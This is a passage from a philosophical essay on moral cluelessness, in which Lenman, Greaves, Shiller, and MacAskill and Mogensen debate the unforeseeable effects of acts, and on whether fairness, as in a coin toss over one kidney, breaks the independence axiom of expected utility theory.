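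The limit applies to consistent effects. If the influences interact, one of them might have a large effect on a particular person on a particular day and the opposite effect on someone else, as with butterfly effects. Gelman's argument also doesn't rule out large effects from a few strong causes, such as a change in the law or a large sum of money.

### Predicting an outcome and predicting a difference

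The difference between forecasting an event and forecasting an effect matters most when outcomes are hard to predict. Suppose a school offers tutoring to 2,000 pupils chosen at random from 4,000. Grades vary with a standard deviation of 0.70 points, and tutoring raises the average by 0.10. The standard error of the measured difference is

0.70 × √(1/2,000 + 1/2,000) ≈ 0.022

so the trial would almost certainly detect the effect. But knowing who had a tutor would give an R² of only about 0.005 for predicting a pupil's grade. The school could be confident that tutoring helps on average and still have almost no idea how any particular pupil will do.

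The reverse can also happen. If parents usually hire tutors for children who are struggling, having a tutor will predict low grades outside the trial, even though tutoring raises them. A model trained on ordinary records could use this pattern to predict grades accurately, but a school that mistook the pattern for an effect would cancel the tutoring. Similarly, the city's eviction model can identify families at high risk, but it can't show whether help with the rent will keep them in their homes. Lundberg and colleagues therefore advise decision-makers to focus less on how accurate predictions are and more on whether using them leads to better results.

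Anyone who repeated the song market experiment could expect that sorting the songs by downloads would make success more unequal, even though nobody could have known that "Lockdown" would win in one world and come fortieth in another. Knowing the effect of sorting is more useful for estimating the expected value of an act, because it concerns how the agent's actions change the probabilities of outcomes.

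It can still fail when the agent acts in a new place. The download counts had similar effects on inequality among teenagers and older listeners, but different songs did well. Salganik and Watts found that using the shares from a world in the third experiment to predict a world in the second reduced the error by only 2%, compared with guessing 1/48 for every song. Predicting in the other direction increased the error by 3%. A policy's success in one city may likewise depend on something about that city that nobody thought to measure.

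Trials also measure only the effects that researchers follow up. Milkman's team could count the gym visits each programme added over a few weeks, but could not tell whom the members would meet there. Over a lifetime, or over later centuries, those meetings might matter more than the exercise.

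## The bandit who spared an ancestor of Hitler: consequences nobody can foresee

In *Consequentialism and Cluelessness* (2000), James Lenman objects to consequentialism on the grounds that actions have distant effects nobody can foresee. His main example, which Shiller quotes in *Chance and the dissipation of our acts' effects*, is set in southern Germany a hundred years before the birth of Jesus. A bandit named Richard raids a village and kills everyone except a pregnant woman, Angie, whom he spares on a whim of compassion. Angie is an ancestor of Adolf Hitler, who would never have existed if Richard had killed her.

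Sparing Angie was surely the one decent thing Richard did that day. But because Hitler was her descendant, it may have been among the worst acts in history if judged by its actual results.

Most people of Angie's time who have any twentieth-century descendants are probably ancestors of Hitler, as she is. The number of places in a family tree doubles with each generation back, and Shiller estimates that there are about 2^100, or 10^30, lines from Hitler to Angie's generation. Far fewer people were alive then, so the same people must appear in the tree many times. Many of Hitler's contemporaries also owed their existence to Angie, and nobody knows what the people born in their place would have done.

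### How a short delay changes who is born

Much smaller acts can also change who exists later. In *Cluelessness* (2016), Greaves imagines stopping on the way home to help an old woman across the road. This slightly changes the timing of both their journeys, which delays or speeds up other people by a few seconds. Some of those people will conceive a child that day. *The Paralysis Argument* (MacAskill and Mogensen 2019) explains that about 200 million sperm compete to fertilise an egg, so a difference of milliseconds is likely to change which one succeeds and therefore which child is born. Everything that child goes on to do is then an effect of helping the woman.

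An eighty-year life lasts about 29,000 days. If each person has one child on average, slightly altering one day for 29,000 people would alter about one conception. MacAskill and Mogensen set a much higher threshold of 700,000 days, and accept that a drive to the supermarket may not reach it. But the drive could slightly change the rest of many people's lives, which adds up to far more days. If the number of changed people doubles with each generation, one changed child leads to about a million changed people after twenty generations.

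Lenman's argument can be set out in steps:

1. Many acts change who is later born, either directly or by slightly altering what other people do.
2. These changes spread through later generations, and different people make history go differently.
3. The distant effects of such acts are therefore far larger than the effects anyone can foresee, and nobody has any idea whether they will be good or bad overall.
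4. If consequentialism is true, the rightness of an act depends on all its effects.
5. So if consequentialism is true, we have almost no idea which acts are right.
6. But we clearly do know that some acts are wrong.
7. So consequentialism is false.

An ethics handout from MIT OpenCourseWare applies the last steps of the argument to Hitler. The Holocaust greatly changed which people were later born, so a consequentialist would have to admit that it is almost impossible to tell whether Hitler acted wrongly. This objection is harder to dismiss than the complaint that consequentialism gives no guidance. A consequentialist can attribute the lack of guidance to our ignorance of the facts, but that ignorance doesn't make it any more plausible that Hitler may have acted rightly.

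The handout suggests that a consequentialist might deny the second step, because the Holocaust might have happened without Hitler. Cowen, in *The Epistemic Problem Does Not Refute Consequentialism*, finds this kind of reply implausible. Tolstoy thought that even Napoleon made no difference to history, but Lenman's argument requires only that a few people make a difference, as Hitler, Lenin and Mao seem to have done.

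### Ripples on a pond

In 1903, G. E. Moore hoped that an act's distant effects would not matter much. He suggested that the further we look from the time of an act, the more events depend on other circumstances, until the act's effects are only "trifling modifications spread over a very wide area". J. J. C. Smart later compared these distant effects to the furthest ripples from a stone dropped in a pond.

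Changes in who is born are a strong reason to doubt this. The difference between everything one child does in her life and everything another would have done is usually much larger than the benefit of getting across a road. Greaves adds that the number of changed people grows with each generation, whereas a ripple weakens as it spreads. Moore also wrote at a time when people knew little about genetics.

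Another hope is that the good and bad effects will cancel out. Suppose an act has a million later effects, each equally likely to add or subtract one unit of value, independently of the rest. The average effect will be very close to zero, but the total probably won't be. For n effects, the typical distance of the total from zero is

√(2n/π) ≈ 0.8 × √n

which is about 800 units here. If helping the woman is worth one unit, the probability that helping turns out better overall is only about 50.04%. Greaves concludes that nobody can justifiably be much more than 50% confident that one act will have better actual consequences than another.

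So Lenman seems to be right about actual results, at least if there are facts about what each act would lead to.

### Equal and opposite stories

The main reply is to compare expected values instead. Suppose Richard knows sparing Angie would save two lives, hers and her child's. He also thinks there is a 1% probability that only sparing her would lead to a dictator who kills ten million people, and a 1% probability that only killing her would.

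| | Probability | Sparing Angie | Killing Angie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dictator only if he spares her | 1% | −9,999,998 | 0 |
| Dictator only if he kills her | 1% | 2 | −10,000,000 |
| No difference | 98% | 2 | 0 |
| Expected value in lives | | −99,998 | −100,000 |

The possible dictator lowers the expected value of both acts by 100,000 lives, so sparing her is still better by two lives. Greaves calls this situation simple cluelessness. The unforeseeable effects probably determine which act actually has better consequences, but they do not change the difference in expected value. This also helps with Feldman's objection that nobody can work out the expected value of a prescription, because a doctor can compare two drugs without knowing the total expected value of either.

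But the two probabilities must match very closely. If Richard thought a dictator was more likely after sparing her by just one chance in five million, that difference would cancel out the two lives saved. Greaves treats the probabilities as exactly equal because, for every story in which helping leads to a dictator, there is an equally plausible one in which not helping does. It would be arbitrary for someone with no evidence either way to be 90% confident in one of these stories.

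Friederich (2025), in *Causation, Cluelessness, and the Long Term*, objects that the probabilities of many distant effects are not exactly the same for both acts. Someone who helps an old woman across the road is more likely to be friends with her five years later, or to fall in love with her son. He therefore calls a case simple if there is no reason to think that either act's unforeseeable effects would tend to be substantially better. This definition fits ordinary cases better, but small differences in probability can matter when the stakes are enormous.

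### Can we assume that the probabilities are equal?

Lenman objects that the reply depends on the principle of indifference, under which people should give equal credence to possibilities when their evidence doesn't favour any of them. The principle can contradict itself. In lecture slides, Greaves gives the example of a book drawn from a shelf. The credence that the book is red should be 1/2 if the options are "red" and "not red", but 1/5 if they are red, green, blue, yellow and some other colour.

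Greaves replies that this shows only that the unrestricted principle is false. It still seems right for someone who knows nothing about a coin to have a credence of 1/2 in heads, and many medical statistics start from similar assumptions. Nobody has yet stated exactly when the principle applies, but it seems to apply to the case of the old woman. I agree, because the stories come in natural pairs that differ only in which act leads to the dictator, whereas there is no natural way to divide up the colours.

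Mason (2004), in *Consequentialism and the Principle of Indifference*, defends the principle differently, conceding that we can't justify it independently but arguing that we need it for any practical reasoning. P. F. Strawson similarly regarded learning from experience as part of what it means to be rational. If Mason is right, giving up the principle would damage practical reasoning in general, not just consequentialism.

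*Consequentialism and Cluelessness*, a forum post with the same title as Lenman's paper, claims that no principle is needed, because saving a child has an expected value of one life saved and our ignorance alone gives no reason to change that figure. This seems too hasty, since the expected value includes the distant effects, and leaving the figure at one life assumes that they balance out.

It can also be unclear which effects count as unforeseeable. Suppose a donor has one free afternoon, enough time to learn how a charity affects either schools or local jobs, but not both. Each effect is foreseeable on its own. If she must ignore only what she couldn't foresee, the right choice may depend on which effect we arbitrarily count as foreseeable. She avoids this problem if she relies on her current evidence, and she can then treat the afternoon's research like the laboratory test that Jill could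 run before choosing a drug.

### A dog on a Normandy beach

Lenman also doubts that a small known benefit should decide a choice when so much else is at stake. In his example, as Cowen describes it, a general planning the D-Day landings has to choose between two beaches. One is probably much better for defeating Hitler, but the general has no idea which. The only known difference is that landing on beach A will break a dog's leg. An expected-value calculation therefore favours beach B, but Lenman thinks the dog's leg is at best an extremely weak reason to choose it.

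Cowen thinks we have this intuition because many comparisons are rough. If someone can't say whether Mozart or Beethoven was the better composer, finding one more short piano piece by Beethoven wouldn't settle the question, but finding fifty more of his symphonies, all as good as the Fifth, probably would. Similarly, if landing on beach A would kill a hundred civilians and the beaches were otherwise the same as far as anyone knew, the general should obviously choose B. Cowen concludes that uncertainty about the distant future gives us reason to concentrate on large benefits, such as preventing a nuclear attack on Manhattan, and to give less weight to small ones.

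It is not clear that small consequences should count for any less. A broken leg hurts the dog just as much during an invasion as on any other day, and the general loses nothing by avoiding it. Cowen's example of the civilians works because a hundred deaths matter more than a broken leg, not because they are large compared with the outcome of the war.

He also offers an argument for stopping the Manhattan bomber that seems to avoid estimates of the distant future. An asteroid might soon destroy the Earth, in which case only the near effects would count, and they clearly favour stopping the bomber. If nobody can estimate the effects in the other cases, this case should decide the matter. But the argument still treats those other cases as favouring neither choice, so it doesn't avoid the principle of indifference.

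### When the reasons don't mirror one another

Greaves thinks some choices raise a more serious problem, which she calls complex cluelessness. In these cases, there are reasons to think one act's unforeseeable effects would tend to be much better, different reasons to think the other act's effects would, and no clear way to weigh these reasons against each other.

Greaves's main example is the Against Malaria Foundation, a charity that gives away insecticide-treated bed nets. It is popular with effective altruists, people who try to do as much good as possible with their time and money. In her slides, she uses a cost of $3,000 for each young child saved, or about $50 for each of 60 years of healthy life. But saving children also affects the size of the population. The survivors may have children of their own, while parents may choose to have fewer children when more survive. If the population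 grows, this could put more pressure on the environment or bring benefits. Outside funding might also make governments less likely to build good health services of their own.

Unlike the paired stories about a dictator, the arguments that the world has too many people don't mirror the arguments that it has too few, so the principle of indifference doesn't require the donor to give them equal credence.

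Suppose that the indirect effects of saving one child will be either a gain or a loss of 600 years of healthy life. If the donor's credence in a gain is p, the expected value of saving the child is

60 + 600p − 600(1 − p) = 1,200p − 540

which is positive if p is above 45%. With a credence of exactly 50%, it would be 60, the same as the direct benefit. But if her evidence supports nothing more precise than a range from 30% to 70%, the expected value could be anywhere from −180 to 300.

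Philosophers call such a range an imprecise credence. A person with imprecise credences has a whole set of probability assignments, and the expected value of an act can differ from one to the next. Greaves considers three rules for what she may then do:

| Rule | When an act is permissible | Giving | Not giving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberal | No other act is better on every assignment | Permissible | Permissible |
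| Restrictive | No other act is better on any assignment | Impermissible | Impermissible |
| Supervaluational | Definitely, if it is best on all of them; definitely not, if it is best on none | Indeterminate | Indeterminate |

Greaves thinks the supervaluational rule best explains why such choices feel uncomfortable. Under the other two rules, giving and not giving have the same status, so the donor could pick either, just as Buridan's ass could have eaten from either of the two equally good options it starved between. Under the supervaluational rule, she wants to do something permissible, but there is no settled answer about which act is permissible.

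The liberal rule also permits burning a net that would have saved a child, at least if only consequences count, because burning it has an expected value between −300 and 180. Hardly anyone would accept this. In *Maximal Cluelessness* (2021), Andreas Mogensen argued that such a permissive rule conflicts with many of the rankings of good causes that effective altruists propose. The donor could instead settle on a best guess about p and maximise expected value, which Greaves allows may be the correct answer. That seems better than permitting people to burn nets, even though the donor may find it hard to defend her exact number.

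Many everyday choices have the same structure, including whether to have children, which job to take and whether to give up coffee, yet few people feel paralysed by them. So Greaves thinks the donor's unease may be excessive or may have some other cause.

In *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited*, Yim (2019) argues that the distinction between simple and complex cases fails, so cluelessness is a bigger problem than Greaves believes. The line is hard to draw even in Lenman's example. The stories about a dictator are symmetrical, but sparing Angie also adds people to the population, just as saving a child from malaria does. Moving one's hand to the left is a much clearer case of simple cluelessness.

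### Sensitive and insensitive causes

Friederich suggests using the sensitivity of causes to separate the worries about malaria nets that deserve attention from those that don't. A cause is sensitive if it would not have had its effect under slightly different background conditions, and insensitive if it would have had the effect under a wide range of them. Pressing a switch is an insensitive cause of a lamp turning on, because it works whatever the weather and whoever is in the room. Helping an old woman across the road is a sensitive cause of the birth of a particular child, Max, because it leads to that birth only if countless other things happen exactly as they do.

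In most cases of simple cluelessness, the unforeseeable effects have sensitive causes, whereas complex cluelessness usually involves several insensitive causes that work against one another. One exception is a traveller at a fork who has no idea which road leads to the harbour. Her cluelessness is simple, even though each road's destination never varies.

Friederich applies this to three worries about the charity:

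- Saving lives in poor countries might lead to ecological collapse. This would be a highly insensitive effect, and the record of recent decades counts against it, because child mortality and extreme poverty have fallen without the catastrophes that some writers predicted.
- The nets might do harm under local conditions. The charity evaluator GiveWell looked for several such effects, including mosquitoes' resistance to insecticide, damage to local markets for nets and the loss of skilled workers from other jobs. It judged that none was likely to outweigh the benefits.
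- One child who survives might become a brutal military leader. This would depend on a long series of coincidences, and Friederich thinks donors can ignore it.

The first two replies make the charity look considerably better, but they rely on effects that people can study over years or decades, so they are much weaker evidence about the next thousand years. Friederich argues that we can ignore the future leader because it would be arbitrary to call the donation "the" cause when so many other events were equally necessary. This can't be the whole reason, because if a reliable oracle told Richard that sparing Angie would lead to Hitler, he could hardly ignore it, even though the effect would be just as sensitive. A donor can ignore the future leader because she has no more reason to expect one if she gives than if she doesn't.

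According to Shiller, Joanna Burch-Brown (2014) argued that we can know something about the typical effects of a type of action even if we can't foresee what a single act will do. The tutoring trial, for example, provides this kind of knowledge. Such knowledge is a good reason to follow habits and policies with a proven record, though no trial has run long enough to measure an effect over several centuries.

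### Aiming at the distant future

In a 2020 lecture, Greaves suggested choosing acts mainly for their expected effects on the distant future, for example by trying to prevent human extinction. Friederich answers that such acts often involve complex cluelessness too. Research on reflecting sunlight away from the Earth might reduce global warming, or it might weaken governments' efforts to cut emissions and lead to more warming. Reducing nuclear stockpiles might make war less destructive, but it might also make a first strike more tempting. Nobody can check the past results of policies like these the way donors can check a malaria charity's.

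Schwitzgebel (2023), in *The Washout Argument Against Longtermism*, shows how easily one can make such an argument support a terrible act. Suppose that the risk of human extinction is 2% per century. Humanity then has a 13.3% chance of surviving for 10,000 years. Now suppose that a nuclear war would have a 5% chance of destroying everyone, but would otherwise frighten the survivors into reducing the risk to 1.9% per century. The chance of surviving for 10,000 years would be

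0.95 × 0.981^100 ≈ 14.0%

so the war would slightly improve humanity's prospects. Schwitzgebel doesn't recommend starting one. His point is that people can invent many stories like this about the distant future and have no good way to test them. He uses another calculation to suggest that even effects whose direction we know may add very little. If an act has a one in ten quadrillion chance of producing a trillion happy descendants, and each tenfold increase in their number is twenty times less likely, the expected total is only

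1/10,000 + 1/20,000 + 1/40,000 + … = 1/5,000

of a happy life. If each tenfold increase were only ten times less likely, every term would be 1/10,000, and the sum would keep growing as long as larger populations remained possible. The result therefore depends on how quickly the probabilities fall, which nobody knows.

### Two biased coins and a hundred tosses

Shiller argues that Moore was right after all if the world contains enough real chance. Richard's mercy made Hitler's birth possible. But judged from Richard's time, it may hardly have changed the probability that some genocidal dictator would rise in the twentieth century, because unlikely events in between could have produced many different people and histories. Similarly, putting the three of diamonds on top of a pack before a fair shuffle doesn't change the chance that it will be on top afterwards.

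Shiller illustrates this with two coins, one that lands heads 98% of the time and one that lands tails 98% of the time. Someone starts with one of them and switches to the other whenever a toss lands against the coin's bias. Each toss has a 2% chance of causing a switch, so the influence of the starting coin is multiplied by 0.98 − 0.02 = 0.96 with every toss. The probability that the nth toss lands heads therefore differs by 0.96ⁿ depending on which coin she started with.

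| Number of tosses | Final head, starting with the heads coin | Final head, starting with the tails coin | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.0% | 2.0% | 0.960 |
| 10 | 83.2% | 16.8% | 0.665 |
| 50 | 56.5% | 43.5% | 0.130 |
| 100 | 50.8% | 49.2% | 0.017 |
| 200 | 50.01% | 49.99% | 0.0003 |

The preprint gives the difference after a hundred tosses as less than 0.01. This is correct for the difference between either start and an even chance, which is about 0.008. The difference between the two starts is about 0.017. The larger figure is the right one for choosing between two acts, but using it doesn't affect Shiller's conclusion, because both figures get as small as we like with more tosses.

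The full argument treats the futures that an act leaves open as a sample from all the futures that were open before. Large random samples from the same population closely resemble each other. So if two acts each leave open a huge number of futures, and each set is like a random sample, broad kinds of future will be about equally common in both. Shiller distinguishes these broad kinds by differences that people would care about, such as whether there is a genocide, and not by the position of every grain of sand.

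The number of futures is large enough if chance events are common. Shiller estimates that the future could have about 10^31 different levels of total value. A pack of cards has about 10^67 possible orders, so if each order led to a different future, a single shuffle would make possible about 10^36 futures for every level.

It is much less certain that the samples are like random ones. If every future that follows from an act shares the same small bias, adding more futures won't remove it. Shiller expects no shared bias because the effects of a routine act pass through countless later events, each of which can redirect or reverse them. Angie's descendants would also have been no more likely than anyone else's to become dictators.

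The argument therefore has less force for acts whose effects are irreversible or keep pushing in one direction. Destroying both coins after the first toss would affect every later result. Causing human extinction would be like this, and adding greenhouse gas to the air can have a lasting effect on the climate. The argument may also not apply to malaria nets if they change the size of the population for a long time. So Shiller's argument helps more with simple cluelessness than with complex.

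It also requires chance in the fundamental laws of nature. In a deterministic world, each exact act can lead to only one future, and Hitler would almost certainly not have been born if Richard had killed Angie. Park's argument about mixing doesn't depend on fundamental chance, but human history may not mix in that sense.

Even a tiny change in probability can matter if the stakes are large enough. Shiller gives 10^−20 as an example of a shift too small to count as a massive effect. But Friederich reports that Greaves and MacAskill consider 10^24 future people a conservative estimate. If an act lowered the probability of all those lives by 10^−20, the expected loss would be 10,000 lives. We would still need a reason to think the shift is as likely to help as to harm, so Shiller's argument makes us rely less on the principle of indifference but doesn't replace it.

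### A reason never to leave the house

Lenman thought cluelessness favoured moral theories that pay less attention to consequences. MacAskill and Mogensen argue that many of those theories have a worse problem. Most of them hold that doing harm is worse than allowing an equal harm, and that avoiding harm matters more than providing an equal benefit. These two claims explain why a driver may not run over one person on a narrow path to reach five others in time to save them.

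In one thought experiment, anyone who rolls a pair of enchanted dice gets a dollar. If the total is below average, the roll saves a life, and otherwise it kills someone. On these theories, nobody should roll the dice, because the chance of saving a life doesn't make up for the chance of killing someone.

A drive to the supermarket has similar effects. It changes who is later born, and some of those people will cause fatal accidents, while others will prevent deaths that would otherwise have happened. Suppose that the drive will eventually cause 100 deaths and prevent 100 others, and that a death one causes counts twice as much as a death one prevents. The score for driving is then

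100 − 2 × 100 = −100

and no bag of groceries is worth that much. If staying at home only allows deaths to happen, they don't get the extra weight, so staying at home is better. The same reasoning applies to nearly everything people do, and MacAskill and Mogensen conclude that these theories require people to do as little as possible. They intend this as a reason to reject the theories as they stand, and not as advice.

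The replies that help a consequentialist don't help here. Harms and benefits no longer cancel even if they are equally likely, because the harms have more weight. Shiller's argument doesn't solve the problem either, because even if the drive may barely change the probability of a broad kind of future, it will still lead to the deaths of particular people who would otherwise have lived.

Lenman says that unforeseeable effects are morally irrelevant. MacAskill and Mogensen answer that there is no sensible threshold of probability below which risks stop mattering. Someone might reasonably press a button that has a tiny chance of killing one person, but she should reconsider if she learns that it has the same chance of killing a million. One might also say that people are not responsible for harm that others freely choose to do. But an arms dealer who sells weapons to a brutal dictator seems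 to share responsibility for the killings, even if the dictator could have bought the weapons elsewhere.

Another reply is that the drive makes nobody's prospects worse. Before it happens, each person is as likely to benefit from its distant effects as to suffer from them, and the driver gets her groceries. MacAskill and Mogensen compare this to a town that buys a self-driving ambulance, which will run over a pedestrian whenever this is necessary to save more people on board. Everyone in the town might be safer with the ambulance, but MacAskill and Mogensen think most people who accept a rule against harm would still object to it. The comparison doesn't seem decisive, because the town knows in advance how the ambulance will kill people, while the driver has no reason to connect her trip with any particular kind of death.

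It is also doubtful that staying at home only allows things to happen. If an earthquake throws a man on top of a woman and he lies there until she suffocates, he has done more than let her die. Staying at home also leads to a future that would not otherwise have happened, with its own accidents and dictators. MacAskill and Mogensen think this makes little difference because inactivity normally counts as allowing, though they admit they are not completely sure their argument requires people to sit still.

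Their preferred way out is to act for the sake of the very distant future. Someone who works to prevent human extinction can weigh enormous expected benefits against the unforeseeable harms. But this permits only acts that serve the distant future, so she would need to direct her whole life towards it, including her trips to the supermarket. She would also need to know which acts make that future better, which can be difficult, as Friederich's example of nuclear stockpiles suggests.

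## One kidney, two patients and a coin toss: does value depend on what might have happened?

A drive to the supermarket may make nobody's prospects worse and still lead to the deaths of particular people. The difference between people's prospects and what happens to them also matters in a simpler case. A hospital has one donated kidney and two patients, Ann and Bob, who need it equally, would benefit equally and have waited equally long. It can give the kidney to Ann outright, or toss a fair coin to decide who gets it.

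| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Give it to Ann | Ann gets it | Ann gets it |
| Toss the coin | Ann gets it | Bob gets it |

Many people think the hospital should toss a coin, as Bradley and Stefánsson (2023) note in *Fairness and risk attitudes*. The outcome is equally good whichever patient gets the kidney, but a toss gives the one who misses out a fair chance.

If all that counts is who gets the kidney, averaging can't support this view, because a random mixture of acts can't have a higher expected value than the best act in it. The same was true of the commuter's coin toss between two departure times.

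The preference for the toss breaks the independence axiom. The toss is an equal mixture of "Ann gets it" and "Bob gets it". Replacing "Bob gets it" with "Ann gets it", which is equally good, turns the toss into giving Ann the kidney outright. By independence, this replacement should make no difference. The preference also breaks a weaker principle, state dominance, by which an option is at least as good overall as another if its result is at least as good however the world turns out. Buchak's theory of risk gives up independence but keeps state dominance, so a hospital that ranked its own options by that theory would have no reason to toss the coin either.

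### The theorem that Diamond attacked

The economist Peter Diamond raised this problem in a two-page comment, *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparison of Utility* (1967). It was a reply to the economist John Harsanyi, who had proved in 1955 that three assumptions lead to something very like utilitarianism:

- Each person's preferences among lotteries satisfy the axioms of expected utility.
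- Society's preferences, meaning those of an impartial planner, satisfy them too.
- If everyone finds one lottery at least as good as another, so does society, and if someone also strictly prefers it, society does too. This is the ex ante Pareto principle.

It follows that society must rank lotteries by a weighted sum of people's expected utilities. In the notation of Segal's slides, *Randomization and Fairness*, the value of a lottery p for n people is

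W(p) = α₁E[u₁(p)] + … + αₙE[uₙ(p)]

where the weights α are all positive. With equal weights, and a utility of 1 for getting the kidney, giving it to Ann scores 1 + 0 and the toss scores 0.5 + 0.5.

The kidney case shows why the theorem rules out caring about equality. Suppose a drug would give each patient a utility of 0.5 for certain. Each patient's expected utility is the same with the drug as with the toss, so by the Pareto principle the drug and the toss are equally good. If society satisfies the axioms, the toss is also as good as giving Ann the kidney. Society must therefore be indifferent between helping both patients equally and helping only Ann.

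Diamond rejected the second assumption. Others doubt that the theorem supports utilitarianism even if all three assumptions are true, because it leaves the same gap between utility and goodness as von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem. *Harsanyi Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* reports that the philosopher John Broome calls this "the standard objection".

### Putting unfairness into the outcome

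Broome replies to Diamond that the table describes the results too briefly. "Ann gets the kidney after a fair toss" and "Ann gets it and Bob never had a chance" are different outcomes, and the second is worse because it is unfair to Bob. If the first is worth 10 and the second 8, the toss scores 10 on both heads and tails, while giving Ann the kidney without a toss scores 8 on both. Averaging then favours the toss, so preferring it breaks no axiom.

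The same method could excuse any choice, leaving the axioms to rule nothing out. Suppose someone prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea. She could say that having tea when she could have had coffee is a different outcome from having tea when she could have had juice, so her preferences don't go in a circle. Broome therefore allows us to distinguish two outcomes only when it is rational to care about the difference. It seems reasonable to care about whether a patient had a chance of getting a kidney, but Broome's restriction means that we need a view about what is worth caring about before we can apply the axioms.

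Broome himself noted another difficulty. The statistician Leonard Savage's version of expected utility theory assumes that a person can rank every way of assigning outcomes to states of the world. One such assignment gives Ann the kidney "after a fair toss that Bob could have won" whether the coin lands heads or tails. No hospital could do this, because Bob could not have won if Ann gets the kidney either way.

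### What would have happened on tails

In *Counterfactual Desirability* (2015), Bradley and Stefánsson object that it isn't enough to label one outcome "fair", because a theory should explain what makes it fair. They give values to combinations of what happens and what would have happened. Suppose the coin lands heads and Ann gets the kidney. The hospital prefers the toss because

V(Ann gets it, and Bob would have got it on tails) > V(Ann gets it, and would also have got it on tails)

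The value of the toss is then an average over two good combinations, one for each side of the coin. Their framework uses the philosopher Richard Jeffrey's decision theory, which does not require independence or Savage's impossible acts. They treat Allais's choices in the same way. Someone who gambles and wins nothing may be worse off if she could have had $1 million for certain than if she would probably have won nothing anyway.

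This approach relies on the claim that Bob would have got the kidney if this coin had landed tails, and the hospital's rule makes that true. It avoids the trouble with Ruth's coin because nobody has to say how an untossed coin would have landed.

Samuelson defended independence by pointing out that heads and tails can't both come up, so what would happen on one side shouldn't affect the choice on the other. Broome similarly asked how something that never happens could affect the value of something that does. His question assumes that only one result is real, unlike the many-worlds reading of quantum mechanics. Bradley and Stefánsson answer that this reasoning confuses independence with the claim that only actual events matter. Someone could care who would have got the kidney on tails, even after the coin lands heads, and care just as much whoever gets it on heads. She would reject the claim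 about actual events, but she need not violate independence.

They also prove that, in their framework, expected utility theory places implausible limits on belief. Suppose a prize is in one of two boxes. If I learn that I would find it by opening the left box, I can infer that I would not find it by opening the right one. The theory rules out this inference because it requires beliefs about the two boxes to be independent. They answer a possible objection, that the result depends on how they state the theory, by arguing that a narrower version, which applies only to fully described outcomes, has the same problem over a smaller range of cases.

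But what would have happened can't be all that matters. If the hospital used a wheel that gave Bob one chance in a million, he would still have got the kidney if the wheel had stopped at his number, but he could reasonably complain that his chance was far too small.

### Is a chance worth having if you lose?

In their 2023 paper, Bradley and Stefánsson treat chances as goods, with each further bit of chance worth less than the one before. If the kidney is worth 100 to each patient and a half chance of it is worth 60, the toss is worth 120 in total and giving Ann the kidney is worth 100. As evidence, they point to people's dislike of unknown odds, such as when many prefer a known 50% chance of a prize to a bet on a ball from an urn with an unknown mix of colours. This preference makes sense if a half chance for certain is worth more than a chance that might be anything from 0 to 1.

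Buchak's theory has the opposite implication when we apply it to the patients. With r(p) = p², a half chance of the kidney is worth only 25 to each of them, so the toss is worth 50 in total. A planner who accepted those values would toss the coin only if she disliked inequality enough to give up half the benefit.

If chances are goods, and a half chance is worth more to an adventurous patient than to an anxious one, then the hospital might, oddly, do the most good with a coin biased towards the adventurous patient. Bradley and Stefánsson accept this in principle, but add that in practice planners rarely know enough about people's attitudes to risk, and that such a policy would encourage everyone to become less cautious.

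It is also unclear how the chance benefits Bob if he loses and dies. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve (2012), in *Decide as You Would with Full Information!*, distinguish two answers. The first is that the chance no longer adds to Bob's well-being once he has lost, but the hospital still treated him fairly. The second, which they discuss through the work of David Wasserman, is that a lottery only prevents favouritism. If everyone already knows that the hospital is impartial, it may as well give the kidney to Ann. Anyone who accepts the second answer can keep the independence axiom and reject Diamond's example.

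### Why not toss again?

Suppose the hospital tosses the coin and it lands heads. The hospital can now give Ann the kidney or toss again. If a minute ago tossing was better than giving her the kidney, it seems to be better now, and the same will be true after every later toss, so a hospital that always takes the better option will never give anyone the kidney.

The economist Mark Machina answered arguments of this kind in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty* (1989). They assume that a choice should depend only on what can still happen, not on risks that are already over. According to *Betweenness Satisfying Preferences* (1990), Machina called this assumption "essentially a dynamic version" of the separability that people who break the independence axiom already reject. So the argument can't show that these people are irrational without assuming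 that they are wrong. The hospital can say that Bob has had his chance, and that it now has a reason to give Ann the kidney that it didn't have before the toss.

Bradley and Stefánsson add, in *Fairness, Ambiguity and Dynamic Consistency*, that if the hospital tosses again when Ann wins but not when Bob wins, Ann's overall chance is only 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4, and Bob's is 3/4. Tossing again only when Ann wins would therefore make the procedure unfair. Tossing again after either result would keep the chances equal, but they were already equal with one toss, so the hospital would gain nothing from the second.

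The case is harder if there is a third patient, Carol, who would benefit slightly more from the kidney than Ann or Bob would. Suppose the hospital still prefers a toss between Ann and Bob because it spreads the chances more evenly. Once the coin has landed, there are no chances left to equalise, and giving the kidney to Carol would do the most good. A hospital that foresaw this would conclude that it would not abide by the result, and would give Carol the kidney from the start.

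Bradley and Stefánsson reply that the chances benefited Ann and Bob, and that the hospital would destroy this benefit if it ignored the result. The hospital therefore has a reason to keep to its plan, and it can foresee that it will. *Instrumental Rationality Without Separability* (2018) similarly argues that if people value their prospects for their own sake, their choices over time can't show that these people are irrational.

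These replies require the hospital to pick a moment at which chances count. *Assessing risky social situations* (Fleurbaey 2009) cites a proposal by Larry Epstein and Uzi Segal to calculate everyone's expectations at one relevant time and let later decisions depend on the past. But it isn't obvious which time is relevant. If it was pure luck that Ann's name came first in the hospital's files, one could say that the patients had already had a fair lottery. The hospital must also decide which side of the coin stands for Ann before anyone sees how it lands, so it should refuse a free look at the result. Free information about the two drugs could never do harm in Jill's case, but free information could do harm here, because the hospital can give both patients a chance only if it doesn't know the result when it assigns the sides.

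### A gamble that everyone wants

The two patients had equal claims to a kidney that the hospital couldn't divide. Now suppose a planner can either toss a coin, which will give one of two people 100 and the other 0, or give each of them 40 for certain. The numbers measure well-being on a scale that already accounts for dislike of risk, so each person would choose the coin if she thought only of herself.

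| | Coin | Certainty |
|---|---|---|
| Each person's expected well-being | 50 | 40 |
| Expected total | 100 | 80 |
| Sum of square roots in each outcome | √100 + √0 = 10 | √40 + √40 ≈ 12.6 |

An ex ante judgement starts with each person's prospects before the toss, which favour the coin. An ex post judgement starts with how good each final outcome is. Summing square roots, one way to give extra weight to the worse off, favours certainty however the coin lands.

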